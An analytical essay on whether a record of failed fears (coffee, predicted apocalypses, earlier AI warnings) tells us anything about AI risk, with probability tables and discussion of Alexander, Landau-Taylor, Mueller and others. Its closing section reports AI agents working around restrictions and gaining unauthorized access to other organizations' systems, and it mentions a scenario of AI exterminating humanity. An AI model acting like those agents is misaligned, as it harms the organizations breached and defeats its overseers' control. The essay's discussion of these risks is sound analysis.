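A past fear drawn at random is twice as likely to prove unfounded if the claim is true (80 percent) as if it is false (40 percent). Statisticians call this ratio of 2 the likelihood ratio. If the fear does prove unfounded, you multiply the even odds you began with by 2 to get odds of 2 to 1, so your confidence in the claim rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the fear proves correct, the ratio is 20 to 60, or one third, and your confidence drops to 25 percent.

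The calculation changes if an advocate looks through several cases and tells you only that he found an unfounded fear. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely he was to find at least one. With 20 cases, his chance of finding none is 0.2²⁰ if the claim is true and 0.6²⁰ if it is false. Both are tiny, so he was almost certain to find one whether or not the claim is true.

| Cases searched | Chance of finding an unfounded fear if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Your confidence rises from 50% to |
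|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random draw) | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 92.2% | 1.08 | 52% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.996% | 1.00004 | 50.001% |

An example loses most of its value if the advocate picked it from as few as five cases. An honest advocate may simply remember the silliest fear he has read about, but the effect on his listener should be much the same.

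Even the random draw is weaker evidence about AI than about fears in general. Before the draw, an undecided listener would have given any new fear a 60 percent chance of being unfounded, halfway between 80 and 40, and afterwards would give it 67 percent. Applying that figure to AI also assumes that the fear of AI is typical of the group, which people who worry about AI deny.

Real listeners already know about many past fears. If you know of 100, and 50 of them were unfounded, one more unfounded case raises the share to 51 out of 101, or about 50.5 percent. If coffee was already among your 100, the share stays the same. Someone who takes coffee as a reminder of many other panics is relying on that larger record rather than on the coffee case itself.

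### Does coffee prove "literally nothing"?

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the coffee example "proves literally nothing," because you must already have known that at least one fear had not come true. He later concedes that coffee might count as a random data point if the speaker were surveying past fears without bias, but adds that one such point wouldn't mean much because we have so much other evidence about what is dangerous.

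The concession contradicts the word "literally," because a randomly chosen case does carry information, and could carry quite a lot for a listener who knew nothing else. Alexander's reason for his stronger statement applies only to the fact that an unfounded fear exists, not to the fact that this particular fear, chosen without knowing how it would turn out, was unfounded.

In practice the two positions are close, because Jeffries chose a story to reassure people about AI rather than surveying past fears. Readers don't know how many other cases he considered, but he is unlikely to have built a thread on a fear that came true. His example should therefore change their view by an amount near the bottom row of the table, which "almost nothing" would have described accurately.

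Russell's story should also be given less weight, because he chose Rutherford as someone who seems to have been wrong. He could have chosen the scientists who correctly said that perpetual motion was impossible. But Russell, unlike Jeffries, can make his argument without the statistics. Szilard's objection to Rutherford gives a reason why experts may misjudge what others will invent, and readers can assess that reason regardless of how Russell chose the example. Jeffries's account of who attacked coffee, and why, doesn't apply to AI as easily.

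## What a long record of failed fears can show

A single chosen example is almost worthless as evidence, but the coffee example may be meant only to remind readers of the many past fears that came to nothing. Alexander considers this reading on Astral Codex Ten and suggests that a reader might also recall the panics over marijuana and violent video games.

### The list of ignored dangers

Alexander responds with a list of dangers that people worried about too little until the harm was widespread: tobacco, leaded gasoline, global warming, the opioid OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. Anyone who uses past panics as a rule of thumb for judging new fears therefore has to show that panics are more common than ignored dangers. He says this task falls somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle," and admits that insisting on it would eliminate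 more than 90 percent of discourse.

Alexander's comparison should leave out dangers that took everyone by surprise. People are already warning about AI, so the relevant base rate is the share of warnings that prove right, and a danger nobody warned about isn't evidence about that share. Public health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s and the industry sold it anyway, so it belongs in the record as a correct warning, whatever the public thought at the time.

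Some skeptics make the same argument in psychological terms, saying that people tend to worry too much about new things and that we should correct for it. Alexander objects to such reasoning in general in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), where he writes that you can think of biases on both sides of any issue. People might favor colonizing the moon because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike new technology. Likewise, someone can answer a supposed bias toward panic with a supposed bias toward ignoring whatever is frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Deciding which bias to correct for is as hard as deciding which kind of mistake is more common.

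Alexander accepts some appeals to bias, including those that reveal something surprising, such as who paid for a drug trial, and those that quantify the bias. A skeptic who had counted past warnings could therefore use the argument fairly.

### An attempt to count false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did part of the counting in a chapter on false alarms for *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency report. They looked for cases in which a government regulated a risk as a precaution and the risk later turned out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged cases from the policy literature and interviews with experts, then examined each one.

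Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms, or about 5 percent, held up. They were the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease called southern corn leaf blight. In the other 84, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, no government had regulated the supposed danger, or the dispute was about something else, such as a trade-off between two risks.

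This should worry anyone who recites famous panics from memory. Critics of regulation had every reason to pick their best examples, and nearly all of those examples failed Hansen and Tickner's test. But this doesn't mean that 95 percent of warnings are correct, because they began with alleged false alarms instead of a sample of all warnings. Their figure measures how often the allegation holds up. Their definition of a regulatory mistake also excludes any alarm that no government acted on, however silly. The fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe would probably be excluded for that reason, though it is the kind of case LeCun has in mind.

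Nobody has done the count Alexander asked for. It would require a list of every serious warning, including those people forgot because nothing happened, and an agreed way to score each one. The arguments over Y2K show how difficult it is to agree on a score.

### A century of predicted apocalypses

A skeptic could say that saccharin is the wrong comparison, because nobody expected it to end civilization. Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS against the principle that prophecies of doom always fail. One reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that an acquaintance who distrusts experts' long-range forecasts would not accept these examples, because nobody predicted them far enough in advance. Another reader argued that because nobody predicts most big events, a prediction of doom from AI should make doom seem less likely. That doesn't follow. Most patients whom doctors send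 for a cancer test don't have cancer, but patients sent for the test are still more likely to have it than people who aren't.

The Second World War is also a bad example for these readers, because many people predicted it. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor quotes a 1932 speech in which Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. War came seven years later and aircraft did destroy cities, but Baldwin greatly overestimated the result. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed around 7 percent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century.

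Landau-Taylor treats Baldwin's fear as the first of a series. He argues that the public did not expect technology to destroy civilization until after the First World War, which would leave coffee out of the series. Since then people have feared nuclear explosions, worldwide radiation, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming.

He finds much the same pattern each time. Thinkers argue, usually with sound logic, that something would be fatal if taken to an extreme. Some of them then use weaker assumptions to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and the public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest. Landau-Taylor thinks people who warn about AI make the same unjustified leap from saying an apocalypse is possible to saying it is coming soon.

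An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's website describes a similar pattern, the "Tech Panic Cycle", in which alarm fades as people become familiar with a new tool. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It recalls a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine.

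The political scientist John Mueller focuses on war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving toward nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Instead, the Cold War ended with almost no fighting. By Mueller's account, alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were left with AI.

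Some of these fears may not have come true because people acted to prevent what they feared, which is the same difficulty as with Y2K. Landau-Taylor himself reports that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Crop-breeding programs whose founders feared famine helped prevent it. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to," but warnings often lead people to make that decision.

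Landau-Taylor's pattern also describes how a fear spreads, which doesn't show whether the fear is justified. A correct warning would attract careless journalists too. Growing familiarity with a technology doesn't show that it is safe either, since cigarettes were both familiar and harmful. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits, and that technology has become more destructive since 1918. If it has, surviving the earlier inventions is weaker evidence that we will survive the next one.

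His series contains only eight fears. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a short record, puts the chance that the next fear will come true at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number that came true out of n. Even if all eight were false alarms, the estimate is 1/10, the same as the 10 percent chance of extinction from AI that Mueller finds extravagant.

Skeptics would reject this use of the formula because it assumes that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely before you see any cases, and because it treats three related nuclear fears as separate cases. Someone who starts out thinking that apocalypses are extremely rare will get a much lower figure. But that figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption rather than from the eight failed fears.

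### What survivors can observe

A record of failed predictions of extinction is also weak as evidence because nobody would survive to record a successful one. If 1,000 planets like Earth each developed ten dangerous technologies, and each technology had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 350 planets would survive all ten on average. The people on each surviving planet could look back on ten fears of extinction that came to nothing, just as they could if the technologies had been harmless.

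Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters. Some argue that survival is evidence of low risk, because you would have been less likely to exist now if the risk had been high.

The effect applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. People would have noticed if famine had killed a billion people in the 1970s, so the failure of that prediction counts against those who made it. Survivors can also observe near misses. If new technologies often threatened to kill everyone, you would expect some to have killed a large part of humanity, and none has.

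### Which past cases resemble AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rikki Schlott compares AI with technology as a whole. The full headline adds that, judging by history, technology makes lives better. This claim is close to the principle that most technologies don't go wrong, which Alexander dismissed too quickly.

A better reply is that technology's average effect is weak evidence about its worst case. Technology has made lives better overall even though leaded gasoline poisoned many children, because one harmful product barely affects the average. Judging technology by its average effect also assumes that people can go on enjoying the good inventions after a bad one, which extinction would make impossible.

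Other reference classes lead to different conclusions. Landau-Taylor's list of predicted apocalypses makes the fear of AI look unfounded, while a list of health warnings that industry resisted would include tobacco and lead, where the warnings were right. Critch, who objected to Ng's typewriter comparison, thinks of AI as a new species that is smarter than humans, and less capable species have often done badly when humans arrived. Counting past cases can't settle which class is right, because that depends on which features of AI matter most, and the two sides disagree about those.

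### Who gives the warning

The reader who attributed such arguments to distrust of interested parties cited Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man," in which a salesman frightens a householder about storms to sell him a rod. Another reader had seen cryptocurrency promoters' grand claims come to nothing and expected the same of Silicon Valley's claims about AI.

Published critics make similar arguments. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, advises readers to ask who would benefit from a prediction, and notes how much attention one word from an executive can get when his company is about to go public. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry imposed.

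Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander adds that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and when he did not work in technology.

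This is strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the fear to raise their share prices. It is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because people can be sincere and wrong. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are also more likely to make a career of it or found a company, so a group of AI researchers or executives may contain unusually many believers for that reason alone. But, as with Edison, a motive doesn't make a warning false. People who sell lightning rods have a motive to warn about lightning, yet lightning is dangerous and the rods work.

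Other readers thought the argument really expresses distrust of experts' forecasts, particularly long-range forecasts of catastrophe. One answered that people remember experts' humiliating mistakes better than the disasters experts helped prevent, and another added that people even misremember the warnings about the ozone layer and Y2K as mistakes. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) applies this distrust to people who work in AI, whose predictions he says have mostly been wrong. Landau-Taylor gives this some support, noting that specialists have several times wrongly believed they were close to general intelligence.

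Skeptics have made bad forecasts too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander reminds Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, of a 2022 debate. At the time, language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could answer the question, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

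Alexander's examples show that nobody can dismiss one side for its bad record and trust the other. He chose the examples, though, so they don't show that skeptics are worse forecasters than people who worry. If both records are poor, we are left uncertain, and Alexander had already warned Cowen not to confuse uncertainty with safety.

### Failed warnings about AI itself

Earlier warnings about AI should be the most relevant record. Alexander discusses how to judge them in "Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, December 2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander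 concludes that if something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it may happen now isn't proved wrong when it doesn't.

Alexander applies this to people who mock AI safety researchers for worrying each time models get larger. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, and the feared harm did not follow.

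But the doctor must be able to learn something from all those healthy doses. One reader on Astral Codex Ten asked when a person in that position should admit that the danger isn't coming, and another answered with a calculation. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, and you consider each day equally likely. If it hasn't happened after 990 days, you should be only about 50 percent sure that it will happen in the remaining 10. The table extends the calculation to someone who started out undecided.

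| Quiet days so far | Confidence that it will still happen, starting from 99% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| 900 | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| 990 | 49.7% | 1.0% |

Alexander's lesson is therefore right for early warnings but too strong as a general rule. Each day that passes without the event is slight evidence against the danger, and the evidence adds up. Halfway through the period when the event is expected, someone who began undecided should think it unlikely, while someone who began almost certain has little reason to change their mind. For AI, nobody knows how long the period is, or whether to measure it in years or in computing power.

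Some warnings about AI can't be tested this way because they give no date. One of Alexander's readers complained that this makes claims about highly advanced AI impossible to falsify. Mueller similarly complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were 90 percent right. He is correct that ten years would barely test their estimate. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero, surviving the decade should lower your confidence in the 10 percent figure only from 50 to about 47 percent, so it would also be weak evidence that the skeptics were right.

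"AI 2027," a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, is easier to test. Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 is about to begin. Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. In the version where AI exterminates humanity, it does so in mid-2030. It will count slightly against the forecast if 2027 ends without artificial general intelligence, and heavily if 2032 does.

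More direct evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had worked around restrictions and gained access to other organizations' computer systems without permission. Researchers had warned for years that capable AI might pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend, and these agents did. It is as if the patient in Alexander's example has now had side effects, so the doctor has more to go on than general caution.

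The incidents don't show that AI could permanently escape human control, or that it would kill people if it did. The known damage was limited, and an optimist could say that developers learn from such failures while they are still small. The incidents also don't show how common the behavior is, because the companies can report only what they detect. But the incidents are facts about AI, like the design and calculations that Yudkowsky wanted from his bridge builder, and people can investigate them without deciding whether AI is more like coffee or tobacco.
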